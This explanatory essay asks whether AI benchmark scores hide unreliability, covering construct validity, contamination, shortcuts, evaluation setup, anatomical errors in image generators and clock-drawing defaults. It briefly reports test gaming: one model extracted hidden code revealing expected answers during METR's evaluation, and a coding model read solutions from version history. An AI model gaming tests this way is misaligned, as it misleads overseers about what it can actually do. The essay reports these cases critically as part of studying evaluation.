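# Do AI Benchmark Scores Hide Unreliability? Test Performance and Robust Understanding

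## What it would mean for an AI capability to be an illusion

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare AI models. Benchmarks were first used to decide which research to fund. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how they became machine learning's main method of evaluation, so that researchers now judge a new technique largely by whether it beats the previous best score.

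Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, pairs two of those scores that seem at odds. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for exceptional school-age mathematicians, which was enough for a gold medal. On ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks from pictures, the best model in March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High, got 50.6% right, while people got 90.1%. These are different models, so the pair does not show one system excelling at mathematics while struggling with clocks. The clock score has also risen since then. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, put the best result at 66.7% by September. But Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described a similar gap within individual systems. The South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that he told a summit in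 February 2026 that current AI can perform at olympiad-gold level and still make mistakes in elementary mathematics.

It is tempting to conclude that the impressive capability was an illusion. That word runs together three claims, and they need different evidence.

One claim is that the score does not measure the ability. IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model, beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench, which tests models on repairing real software bugs. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, a developer then discovered that the test environment apparently contained the software's full version history, including later repairs, and that the model had read the solutions there. IQuest-Coder may still be quite good at fixing bugs, but this score is very little evidence either way.

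Another claim is that the ability is real but unreliable. A capability is what a system can do at least sometimes under suitable conditions, while reliability is how consistently it does it across repeated runs and changed conditions. For *VIALS-AA* (2026), Artificial Analysis ran models three times on each of 161 tasks about scientific images. The leader in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon, got all three runs right on 103 tasks, or 64%. Some models that solved a similar number of tasks at least once in three tries were much less consistent. The two counts can differ widely. If a model has a 0.8 probability of success on each independent attempt, it will succeed at least once in three tries 99% of the time, but on all three only 51% of the time. Google DeepMind has since built a benchmark around this problem, which Levytam (2026), in *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*,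 describes as a test of whether models answer simple questions consistently across retries and slight variations.

The remaining claim is that the ability is real, and perhaps even dependable on familiar problems, but rests on something other than understanding. For example, a pupil who has memorised the multiplication table up to twelve answers every question from it correctly but cannot work out 13 × 14. The pupil lacks structural understanding, which is command of the rule behind a task and shows in correct answers to cases that look unfamiliar but follow the same rule. A test limited to the table will never reveal this gap, even if it is repeated many times.

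One of these claims can be true while the others are false. A model can understand something and still be unreliable, just as people who understand arithmetic make careless mistakes, and it can have an ability even if the test for that ability is badly built.

### From a score to an ability

A benchmark score records the share of items on which a particular model, under particular settings, gave answers that the scoring rule accepted. To conclude anything about an ability from that score, one has to assume that the items represent the wider range of tasks people care about, that the scoring rule accepts all right answers and no wrong ones, and that answering the items correctly requires that ability.

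Psychologists worked out this problem for traits such as personality, which nobody can check directly. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to benchmarks for large language models and splits a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to write a short answer to each problem, and the metric is whether that answer exactly matches the reference.

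The inference can fail at several points, and psychologists have names for many of them. A test has content validity if its items cover all the important parts of the phenomenon, and predictive validity if its scores forecast later performance. It has convergent validity if its scores correlate with scores on tests of similar things, and discriminant validity if they don't correlate with scores on tests of different things.

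Whether a test is valid depends on who takes it, so the same exam can be valid for people and invalid for a model. A medical licensing exam leaves out nearly everything a doctor needs, such as noticing that the patient in the room is a child. Examiners can leave these abilities out because every human candidate has them. They can also assume that no candidate has read most of the internet. Neither assumption is safe when a model takes the exam, and the exam has no questions that test them.

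Bean and colleagues give two examples of this. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Exams for humans also rarely ask the same question in several phrasings, because a person who can answer one version can normally answer the others. Language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, so testing them on several versions would be informative. A model can even pass questions that would show that a person understands a concept, then misapply the concept in ways no such person would. Researchers call this pattern a potemkin.

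Bean's team, led from Oxford, examined how well benchmark makers handle these issues. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers picked 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, then answered 21 questions about each.

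They found at least one weakness in almost every paper. Most (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one in ten papers used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers usually could not tell a real difference between two models from noise. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

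These figures are less precise than their decimals suggest, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers reached only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The sample also stops in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which are among those that get the most attention. And a paper may describe a valid test without arguing for the test's validity.

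In their review's worked example, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions. The problem arises when people read the score as a measure of "logical reasoning". Much benchmark criticism follows this pattern, in which a score supports a narrow claim but people use it to support a broad one.

### Right answers from the wrong source

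The best-known cause of misleading scores is contamination, which means that test questions or answers were in a model's training data. In February 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the bug-repair benchmark SWE-bench. *The Automated Understudy*, from the commentator's newsletter Notes from the Circus, quotes the finding that every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human repair or verbatim details of the problem statement for certain tasks. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the problem and the answer when given only a task's ID number.

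Contamination can happen without bad faith, because public test questions spread across the web and developers train models on web data. Bean and colleagues also describe a slower version, in which researchers spend years keeping whatever techniques raise scores on a popular benchmark. The field's methods end up fitted to the test, even if no model has memorised any of the questions.

Fresh questions fix ordinary contamination but do much less against a shortcut, which is a cue that yields right answers on the test without the ability the test was meant to measure. The classic example is Clever Hans, a horse that a retired schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof and seemed to add, spell and tell the time. Von Osten was not cheating, and Hans could answer other questioners too. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tried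 using questioners who did not know the answer and blocking the horse's view of the person asking. Hans's accuracy dropped sharply in both conditions, because he had been watching for a tiny, involuntary movement that people made when he reached the right number of taps.

Testing Hans on new sums would never have exposed him, because the cue came with every question. He did have a remarkable ability to read people, which his audience mistook for arithmetic.

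Robert Geirhos and colleagues gave the worry its modern form in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to carry over to harder conditions. One example is an image classifier that seemed to recognise cows but missed them when they weren't standing on grass. The classifier had learned a real pattern, since cows do mostly stand on grass, and this helped it score well on a test drawn from the same kind of pictures.

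Text can contain such cues too. Kyunghyang Shinmun reports a February 2026 test in which a firm that compares AI models asked 131 of them whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Only 31 answered "drive", which is right if the point is to wash the car. Plausibly, most of the models responded to the distance, because short distances nearly always go with advice to walk. The test can't confirm this, and several of those models are now old.

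A related fault is the learned default, an output that a model gives because it was common in training, even when the user asks for or shows something else. Online photographs of clocks tend to show the same few times, such as ten past ten, as the Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026) points out. A model that answers "ten past ten" when shown a clock reading twenty to four would be giving a learned default.

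To find out which of these is at work, researchers do roughly what Pfungst did. They introduce a perturbation, a controlled change to the task such as new names or numbers, and check whether performance drops. Stanford HAI reports an example from planning puzzles. GPT-5 solved 21 of 45 block-stacking problems, but only 12 after researchers scrambled the task descriptions to disguise their structure. The scrambled problems were no harder for LAMA, a conventional planning program that works from the rules and searches through the possible states step by step. It solved 28 of the 45 in both versions.

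A perturbation that leaves the score unchanged is weaker evidence than one that sharply lowers it, because it rules out reliance only on the one cue that the researchers thought to remove.

### How much of the score belongs to the test setup

A benchmark score depends partly on the setup used to test the model, though the discussion so far has treated it as a fact about the model alone. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, an issue of the research group's newsletter that gives its authors' own views, covers each step of that setup from the prompt to the server.

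Of the choices evaluators make in running a test, the biggest effect comes from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions when it works as an agent, carrying out a task in several steps. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. For open models, which many companies host, the choice of host mattered even more. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, and some refused requests when traffic was heavy. Epoch counted such errors as wrong answers in this experiment, which it doesn't usually do, so the spread in scores partly reflects hosting problems. Someone who sees only the final score can't separate those problems from the model's own mistakes.

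In the paper's tests on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, one model averaged between 74% and 80% across different prompts and sampling settings. The Decoder attributed this range to configuration, but the paper reports that the differences were not statistically significant. With 198 questions and a true success rate of 77%, chance alone gives a single run a standard error of about three points, so a six-point range is unremarkable.

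A clumsy scaffold or an unreliable host can also make a capable model look weak, so a low score can be as illusory as a high one.

Scoring decisions can matter more than any of this. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working hours, that the model completes half the time. The model had cheated in some runs, for instance by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. According to Notes from the Circus, METR got about 11 hours when it counted those runs as failures, about 71 when it dropped them and more than 270 when it counted them as successes. METR declined to treat any of the three as a robust measurement.

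### What benchmarks can still establish

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has the most developed argument for paying attention to benchmarks despite their many faults. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) described him as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but not unfixable. He had explained his reasoning earlier in his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

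Hardt accepts nearly all of the critics' points, including that researchers overfit to benchmarks, that models exploit quirks in the data, and that scores mislead, especially in comparisons between people and machines. He asks why benchmarking worked anyway, given that the field broke the textbook rule to keep test data set aside. His answer is that model rankings replicate even though absolute scores don't. The order of models on ImageNet, the picture-sorting benchmark that drove the 2010s boom, carries over well to many other datasets. Researchers even built a deliberately different dataset, ImageNot, which matched ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main models of that era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order despite different accuracies.

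On this view, a benchmark can support the claim that one model is better than another, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that a model has an ability to a stated degree. People who call a capability real or illusory usually have the second claim in mind. A stable ranking also doesn't rule out shortcuts. Ten classifiers could all identify cows by the grass around them and still rank in the same order on a new set of pictures, as long as those pictures also show cows on grass.

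Hardt also doubts that the old stability extends to language models. They train on web data that nobody outside the developer can inspect, so a worse model may rank higher because its training prepared it better for the test. He thinks giving every model the same task-specific training before the comparison would fix this, because all of them would then be equally prepared. Benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking are a harder problem, because adding a few weak models can reorder the strong ones. Evaluation is hardest when models outperform the people who mark them. Models used as judges are biased towards their own output, and even the best statistical correction for this helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

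Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* notes that scores correlate strongly across benchmarks, even when the subjects look unrelated. This is further evidence against wholesale distrust of the scores, because the correlation would be surprising if each score were mostly an accident of its own test. It fits the idea that the tests share some general ability, though Epoch AI suggests that companies may instead work on many domains separately before each release, so that all the scores rise together.

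## Hands, limbs and organs in generated images

Text-to-image models, which generate a picture from a written description, became widely available in 2022. Users soon noticed hands with six fingers and arms that merged into tables, often in pictures that otherwise looked like photographs. A human painter who could render skin and knuckles that well would not get the number of fingers wrong, so the models probably produce realistic pictures in a different way than human painters do.

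### From noise to a picture

Most image generators are diffusion models or closely related flow-matching models. Both learn to turn random noise into pictures. To train a flow-matching model, developers take a picture and its description, generate noise of the same size as the picture, and blend the two images in a random proportion. The network receives the blend and the description and predicts the difference between the picture and the noise. The training program then adjusts the network to make its predictions slightly more accurate.

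Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, set out the loss, which is the number that training pushes down. For a popular version known as rectified flow, it is:

L(θ) = E[ w(t) · ‖v(xₜ, t, c; θ) − (x₁ − x₀)‖² ]

- x₁ is the clean training picture, stored as a long list of numbers, and x₀ is the noise.
- t is a number from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all picture), and xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁ is the blend.
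- c is the description, θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, and v is its prediction.
- x₁ − x₀ is the correct answer, the direction that leads from the noise to the picture.
- ‖…‖² squares the error at every position in the picture and adds up the squares.
- w(t) lets developers count some noise levels more than others, though they often set it to 1. E is the average over pictures, noise samples and values of t.

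To generate a new picture, the program starts from fresh noise at t = 0. At each step, the network predicts a direction based partly on the description, and the program moves the noise a small distance that way. This repeats until t reaches 1.

The loss has no term for the number of fingers or the way an elbow bends. Anatomy affects the loss only through the numbers at each position, so the network learns anatomy only as far as that helps it predict those numbers. When the blend is nearly all noise, many training pictures could lie behind it, and predicting an average of them minimises the expected squared error. The broad layout therefore tends to settle in the early steps and small details in the late ones. By the time separate fingers take shape, the outline of the hand may already be there, and nothing in the procedure requires it to contain exactly five fingers.

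### Why an extra finger costs so little

A finger 20 pixels wide and 80 pixels long covers 1,600 of the 1,048,576 pixels in a 1024 by 1024 picture, or about 0.15%. If each of those pixels is wrong by half the full brightness range, the mean squared error is the same as if every pixel in the picture were wrong by about 2% of that range. A squared-error loss is therefore equal for the two pictures, although a viewer would spot the bad finger at once and might never notice the 2% error.

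This example is only an illustration, because the real loss applies to predictions made from images mixed with noise, and many models work on compressed images. If compression shrinks each side eightfold, the finger still makes up 0.15% of the image but covers only about 25 positions on the compressed grid.

If the small share is the cause, giving hands more weight in training should help. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Control of Digital Human Hand Synthesis* (2024) and *HanDrawer* (2025) both describe systems with an extra loss term for hands and report better hands. But each system also had other new components, so the improvement can't be attributed to the loss term alone.

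Li and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison with FLUX.1-dev, an open model from 2024. They trained it further on pictures of people that annotators had checked for anatomy. With the ordinary loss, the share of its pictures with obvious anatomical defects fell from 41.7% to 39.1%. With FairHuman, a method that adds separate objectives for hands and faces, it fell to 34.6% on the same training data. For SDXL, an older open model, the share fell from 87.3% to 82.0% with the ordinary loss and to 79.1% with FairHuman. Giving hands and faces extra weight seems to help, but most of the defects remain.

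Pixel share also can't explain why hands give so much more trouble than eyes, which are about as small. Unlike eyes, hands hold things and touch other parts of the body. *A Critical Assessment of Modern Generative Models' Ability to Replicate Artistic Styles* (2025) names the resulting occlusion as the main cause of bad hands. A photograph of a hand around a cup may show three fingers, while clasped hands show up to ten in a row. The number of visible fingers therefore varies across training pictures, even though the number on each hand stays the same.

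Hands also take many more poses than eyes do. In *MagicMirror*, a large study of defects in generated images, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that FLUX.1-dev made fewer errors than some newer models. They attributed this to the model's tendency to place people in stable, common poses.

Both explanations are plausible, but neither paper tested its own. A proper test would involve training the same model on sets of photographs that differ only in how often hands are hidden, or only in how varied the poses are.

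### The record since 2022

Early image generators made errors in bones as well as in outward appearance. *What Does DALL-E 2 Know About Radiology?* reports on X-rays that OpenAI's 2022 model generated from short prompts. The general structure was recognisable, but several knees lacked a fibula, the thinner bone of the lower leg, and small bones of the wrist or ankle had fused into one. A hand occasionally had a second index finger.

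At first, developers repaired malformed hands after an image was generated. *HandRefiner* (2023) describes a tool that redraws them. It excluded very small hands, and it could struggle with intertwined fingers because its method of reconstructing the hand's shape fails when much of the hand is hidden.

Researchers then began to count the errors. For *Evaluating Text-to-Image Generated Photorealistic Images of Human Anatomy* (2024), annotators examined 240 pictures from three models. Hands were the worst region, but extra body parts, such as a sixth finger, were the rarest of the five error types. The most common errors were parts that were fused, detached or in the wrong place. The annotators often disagreed about what counted as an error, a problem that affects all of this research.

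*MagicMirror* was much larger, with human labels on 343,269 generated images. Its taxonomy first separates normal images from defective ones, then divides the defects into two groups. The first covers defects in a single subject, such as abnormal human or animal anatomy, misshapen objects, and wrong colours or proportions. The second covers defects in the interaction between subjects, such as two objects that blend together. Some categories have finer labels, including "hand structure deformity", and one image can carry several labels.

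Annotators found defects in 37.0% of FLUX.1-dev's images and 60.4% of Stable Diffusion 3's, with four other models in between. About 62% of the defective images had abnormal human anatomy. The team also trained a model to detect defects and used it to score newer systems on 300 prompts for pictures of people. GPT-image-1, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 45 out of 100, meaning the detector flagged an anatomical defect or found no person in 55% of the pictures. This figure is rough because, on human anatomy, the detector missed 38% of the defects that annotators had marked, and about a tenth of its flags were wrong.

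The team noticed that some models tended to leave difficult parts such as hands out of the picture. A model can lower its defect rate that way without drawing hands any better, so the team added a reminder to every prompt and checked that the requested subject was present.

### HAF-Bench and targeted training

Li and colleagues built HAF-Bench to test anatomy alone. It has 500 prompts, 100 in each of five categories: basic anatomy, meaningful hand gestures, contact between parts of the same body, contact with objects, and whole-body poses. The main measure is the anatomical error rate, the share of generated pictures in which the judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, finds a defect. A picture with one bad finger counts the same as one with three bad limbs.

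They also designed ASAP, a training method that uses pairs of pictures. They started with generated pictures of people that annotators had approved, then made a damaged copy of each. Sometimes they had a model redraw one region with an error. Otherwise they altered the skeleton that guided the picture, for instance by changing how its joints connected, and regenerated the picture. Eleven annotators kept 10,652 of about 25,000 candidate pairs.

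The method builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. For each pair it computes a preference gap:

gap = [L_original(sound) − L_trained(sound)] − [L_original(damaged) − L_trained(damaged)]

Here L_original is the model's loss before this training, and L_trained is its current loss. The gap grows when training improves the model's predictions for the undamaged picture more than for the damaged one. ASAP weights errors inside the damaged region 11 times as heavily as errors elsewhere and steers the gap towards a small fixed target, whereas ordinary preference training keeps increasing the gap. On the same pairs, ordinary preference training cut FLUX.1-dev's error rate to 29.3% but lowered its overall quality score from 10.31 to 9.68. ASAP cut the error rate to 28.9%, with a quality score of 10.36.

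| Model | Judge | Error rate before ASAP | Error rate after ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | Gemini 3 Pro | 41.7% | 28.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | People | 45.2% | 26.8% |
| SDXL | Gemini 3 Pro | 87.3% | 76.4% |
| SDXL | People | 97.5% | 85.7% |

The design of the pairs mattered a great deal. With the usual kind of pair, two separate pictures generated from one prompt and ranked by a scoring model, FLUX.1-dev's error rate fell only from 41.7% to 41.5%. These pictures differ in lighting, composition and much else, so the ranking carries little information about anatomy.

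Gemini's verdicts matched people's in 82% of cases, so a single verdict is not very reliable. The overall improvement is better supported, because human raters saw it too, and saw a larger one for FLUX.1-dev. The judge's instructions are a bigger limitation, because they have it flag only severe and obvious defects, ignore background figures and heavily hidden body parts, and pass pictures in doubtful cases. The error rate therefore measures glaring mistakes, and a picture that passes may still contain subtle ones.

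Error rates also depend heavily on the prompts. Untrained FLUX.1-dev had an error rate of 22.3% on 1,250 descriptions from another dataset, covering scenes such as dance and acrobatics. That is about half its rate on HAF-Bench. ASAP lowered the 22.3% rate to 17.6%.

Both models are well behind the commercial leaders, for which the evidence is indirect. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated 18 models from 1 to 10. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 averaged 8.80 for real-world fidelity and Google's Nano Banana Pro 8.45, while Google's older Imagen 4.0 averaged 4.51. These large gaps fit the common impression that gross deformities have become much rarer, but the rating covers far more than bodies. *SalArt-VQA* (2026) collects conspicuous defects in images from Imagen 4, Midjourney and FLUX.2, including wrong finger counts and extra limbs, but it can't show how often they occur. The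 anatomical error rate of the best current models therefore remains unclear.

### Errors that only a specialist can see

Medical illustration is a harder test than drawing hands. Anyone can count fingers, but few people would notice a misplaced coronary artery, so viewers' complaints are less likely to have pushed developers to fix such errors.

Temsah, Alhuzaimi and colleagues (2024), in *Art or Artifact*, used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 to generate 110 pictures of hearts, ten of them normal and the rest showing 20 congenital defects. Thirty-three health professionals rated every picture. They called the anatomy fabricated in 80.8% of the 3,630 ratings and accurate in only 2.5%. The 80.8% is a share of the ratings, though it is often quoted as a share of the images. The normal hearts were rated better, but raters still called them fabricated 47.9% of the time and accurate 11.8%.

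The ratings depended on the rater's background. Ten of the 33 raters were students, interns or residents, and they gave 75.5% of all the "accurate" ratings. Nurses gave overall scores 34% higher than cardiology experts did. Even raters with medical training did not reliably spot the errors, so a lay viewer would have had little chance.

*A Validity Analysis of Text-to-Image Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* (Haider, Prabha and colleagues, 2025) tested DALL-E 3 and three other models of its generation on 736 pictures of the head. DALL-E 3 dates from 2023, so the results describe an older generation of models. Only surface anatomy met the standard for medical illustration. DALL-E 3's average facial proportions were very close to those in a standard atlas, with a profile angle of 171.00 degrees against 170.96. Under the skin, all four models made serious errors in the openings through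 which nerves and vessels pass, the seams between skull bones, and the courses of the nerves and vessels.

*Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 direct tests of AI-generated medical images, which show the same pattern. In one, reviewers scored human-made illustrations of corneal transplants at 97.1% and those of two AI systems at 29.2% and 37.5%. ChatGPT-4o rated the AI pictures much higher than the human reviewers did, an example of models failing to notice defects in pictures. Most of the tests involved models from 2024 or earlier. One of the two tests from 2026 found Google's Gemini the best of four tools on complex structures, but accuracy still fell as complexity increased, and the study covered only 12 images.

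More recent systems produce some images that specialists accept. In a July 2026 study, *Widely available, general-purpose generative AI applications for radiology education*, eight radiologists rated synthetic brain, skull and neck scans of children. In 19 of 22 scenarios, at least one radiologist considered at least one of GPT-5's images good enough for teaching. Only four scenarios had an image that more than three-quarters of the radiologists accepted. All eight accepted a three-dimensional view of a skull fracture. These results are much better than those for the DALL-E 3 hearts, though scans and labelled diagrams are different tasks.

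Image generators also depict some common conditions better than less familiar ones. In *Assessing the quality and educational applicability of AI-generated anterior segment images*, a November 2025 study, twenty ophthalmologists scored AI-generated photographs of the eye. The normal eye and the cataract received the maximum of 25 points, while entropion, in which the eyelid turns inward, received 12.5. This could be because entropion is rarer in the training data or because a lid that folds the wrong way is harder to draw, but the study's results can't separate the two explanations.

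Even the strongest models still fall short on explanatory drawings. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026), a benchmark of natural-science illustrations, gives GPT Image 2 an average of 0.66 for following instructions and 0.70 for precision, but only 0.33 for "reasoning enrichment". The benchmark covers natural science in general, so it doesn't give an error rate for anatomy.

Progress is hard to track across these studies because each uses its own topics, prompts and marking scheme. Soylu, Kıyak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert‐validated criteria for evaluating 2D anatomical images* that anatomists have no agreed standard even for choosing ordinary teaching pictures.

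### Learning anatomy or avoiding visible defects

In *Beyond Pattern Recognition*, Kawalec-Rutkowska and Simka (2026) attribute such errors to statistical pattern-matching without anatomical understanding. The article is the expert opinion of two anatomists rather than an experiment. They concede that the limits may come more from a shortage of good anatomical, spatial and clinical data than from an inherent inability. If so, targeted training might overcome them.

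The ASAP results could mean that that training teaches the model more about how bodies fit together, or that it only teaches the model to avoid certain visible patterns, such as a sixth fingertip or a melted knuckle.

The improvement on new prompts, including those from the other dataset, shows that the model didn't just memorise the training pairs. But the training pairs and the test concern the same kinds of visible defect, so a model that had learned only to avoid those defects would also improve on the new prompts. Li and colleagues report that, given prompts such as "counting to five", the trained models sometimes drew plausible hands that did not show the requested count or gesture. They attribute this to the original models' weakness in following descriptions, which may be right, but those pictures would pass a check for deformities whatever the cause.

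Asking a model for a particular hand is more informative than asking for any normal one. *SesaHand* (2026) describes a small test in which commercial models were given a three-dimensional hand shape and asked to draw a realistic hand that matched it. Nano Banana Pro drew a realistic hand that did not match the shape, an error that someone who had not seen the request would have missed. The evidence is limited to a few examples, which come from the makers of a competing method.

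A harder test would ask for an abnormal hand. Some people are born with six fingers on a hand, and an illustrator who understands hands can draw one like this with working joints and a sensible palm. A model that has only learned to avoid extra fingers should keep drawing five, much as image models tend to draw clocks at ten past ten even when asked for another time. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) applies this idea to causal reasoning in general. Across models that included Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-1.5, scores dropped substantially when the prompt described a counterfactual outcome instead of a normal one, and dropped further when the model had to work out the outcome itself. Some models that were strong on normal scenes did not have a matching advantage on counterfactual ones.

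Another useful experiment would be to leave a body part out of the training. If training on pairs with damaged hands also made feet and animal paws more accurate, the model would probably have learned something about jointed limbs in general. If only hands improved, it would more likely have learned a narrow correction. Evaluators would also need to count visible hands before and after training, in case the model had started to hide them, for example in pockets.

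Errors in generated medical images don't settle whether a model understands the outside of the body. A portrait painter can draw excellent hands without being able to name the bones of the wrist, so a model that draws bad skulls might still understand the body's surface well. The errors do rule out the stronger idea that realistic skin comes from a complete internal model of what lies beneath it.

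A wrong picture also doesn't show which part of a system failed. *GRADE* (2026) traces some of Nano Banana Pro's image-editing errors to the final drawing stage, where the model drew familiar patterns instead of following its correct written plan. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark of especially difficult prompts, the bottleneck came before drawing. GPT-Image-2.5's strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 when OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, with no change to the image model. On many of those prompts, GPT-Image-2.5 could draw the right picture once another model had worked out what it should contain.

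## Clocks, angles and perspective in generated images

An analogue clock is a useful test for image generators because the right answer is exact and easy to check. With angles measured clockwise from the 12, a clock that shows m minutes past h obeys two equations:

hour hand = 30h + 0.5m degrees

minute hand = 6m degrees

The hour hand takes 12 hours to cover 360 degrees, so it moves 30 degrees an hour, or half a degree a minute. The minute hand moves 6 degrees a minute. At 2:35 the hour hand is at 60 + 17.5 = 77.5 degrees, just over halfway from the 2 to the 3, and the minute hand is at 210 degrees, on the 7.

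These equations also mean that the minute hand's angle is always 12 times the hour hand's, minus any full turns. For example, 12 × 77.5 is 930, and subtracting two full turns leaves 210. Most pairs of angles don't fit this rule. A dial with its hour hand exactly on the 2 and its minute hand on the 7 looks like a clock but shows no possible time.

At 10:10 the hour hand is at 305 degrees and the minute hand is at 60, so they are almost symmetrical about the 12. Watch advertisements have shown this time for decades, which is probably why image generators default to it.

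### How strong the 10:10 default is

Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, measured this default in October 2026 and tested three ways of overcoming it. Every picture had to contain three identical clocks in a row, which were wristwatches, wall clocks or alarm clocks. The requested times were always 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, in rotating order. The description of the clocks stayed the same, and only the request about the time changed:

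- **No time.** The prompt left the hands free.
- **Digits.** The prompt listed the three times as numbers.
- **Words.** The prompt described where each hand should point. For 2:35, the hour hand went "seven twelfths of the way from the 2 to the 3".
- **Words and a drawing.** The prompt added a plain diagram of the three dials, which a script had drawn, and told the model to copy only the hand angles.

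Cazzaniga ran the first version on 52 models available through Magnific, a commercial platform, and all four versions on the 20 that he had classified beforehand as current. Two AI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, then read every dial. They weren't told which model had made the picture, which prompt it came from or what time it should show. They reported where each hand pointed, and fixed rules turned those positions into a verdict. The two verdicts matched on 96.0% of dials. A third model served as a tie-breaker on the rest, and Cazzaniga decided the few still unresolved.

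With no time in the prompt, 67% of the pictures from the 52 models had all three clocks at 10:10. The 20 current models did no better than the older ones:

| Prompt | All three clocks right | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time | no target | 69% |
| Digits | 34% | 21% |
| Words | 30% | 18% |
| Words and a drawing | 75% | 2% |

Two of the 20 models don't accept a reference drawing, so the last row covers the other 18. For these models, the drawing raised the success rate by 37 percentage points over digits (95% confidence interval 28 to 45). Describing the hands in words changed it by −4 points (−10 to +1), with no sign that the extra detail helped. A repeat on a second platform, with 12 of the same models, gave success rates of 54% with digits, 50% with words and 81% with the drawing.

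The marking was fairly lenient. It allowed errors of up to 30 degrees for the minute hand and 18 for the hour hand, so a model could pass all three clocks with the hour hand pointing at the nearest numeral. Cazzaniga also tried tolerances half as wide, under which an hour hand drawn that way would fail for 2:35 and 11:20. The success rate then fell to 19% with digits and 17% with words, but only to 69% with the drawing. Imprecise readings may explain part of the fall, because both readers had to report positions within the narrower limits.

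The models also differed sharply, which the averages don't show. With digits, eight of the 20 models produced 59 of the 61 fully correct pictures, and 11 produced none.

How often a model defaults to 10:10 doesn't reveal whether it will follow an instruction to draw another time. Some models with a strong default do seem unable to draw other times. Flux.2 Pro, Flux.2 Max and MAI Image 2.5 put every clock at 10:10 in all three versions without a drawing. But Seedream 5 Pro, which put 24 of 27 clocks at 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, got all nine pictures right when the prompt gave the time in digits. Ideogram 4.5 put only 6 of 27 clocks at 10:10, yet got none of its nine pictures right with digits.

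Cazzaniga mentions the full wine glass as another well-known case in which image generators stick to a default despite instructions. Photographs usually show wine glasses partly filled, and generators have tended to draw them that way even when users ask for wine up to the brim. People can disagree about when a glass is full, so it is harder to judge than a clock, which can be checked by the angles of its two hands. He didn't test the glass, so his results don't show how many current models still get it wrong.

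### Why a drawing helps when words do not

To draw 2:35 from digits, a system has to work out where the hands go, connect those positions to places in the picture, and draw convincing hands. The worded prompt already states where the hands go. This brought no improvement, so not knowing how a clock shows the time is probably not the main obstacle. With the drawing, the system can copy the positions instead of connecting a description to places in the picture. Most models then succeed, so they can evidently draw hands at unusual angles. MAI Image 2.5 and Seedream 5 Lite went from no correct pictures in either text version to nine out of nine with the drawing.

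This suggests that the failure lies mostly in turning a verbal description into positions. In six pictures from a pilot run, for example, the requested time appeared as text on the dial, such as in the date window, while the hands stayed at 10:10.

Other explanations are possible. Some models copied the diagram's look as well as its angles, and a flatter, simpler dial may be easier to draw or read. Cazzaniga suggests testing this with the same diagram without its hands. "Seven twelfths of the way" is also an awkward instruction, and better wording might work. Drawing remains a problem for a few models, such as Krea 2, which got none of its nine pictures right even with the diagram to copy.

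A model can copy two angles from a diagram without any knowledge of time, so the 75% measures how well these systems can be steered and is little evidence of whether they understand clocks.

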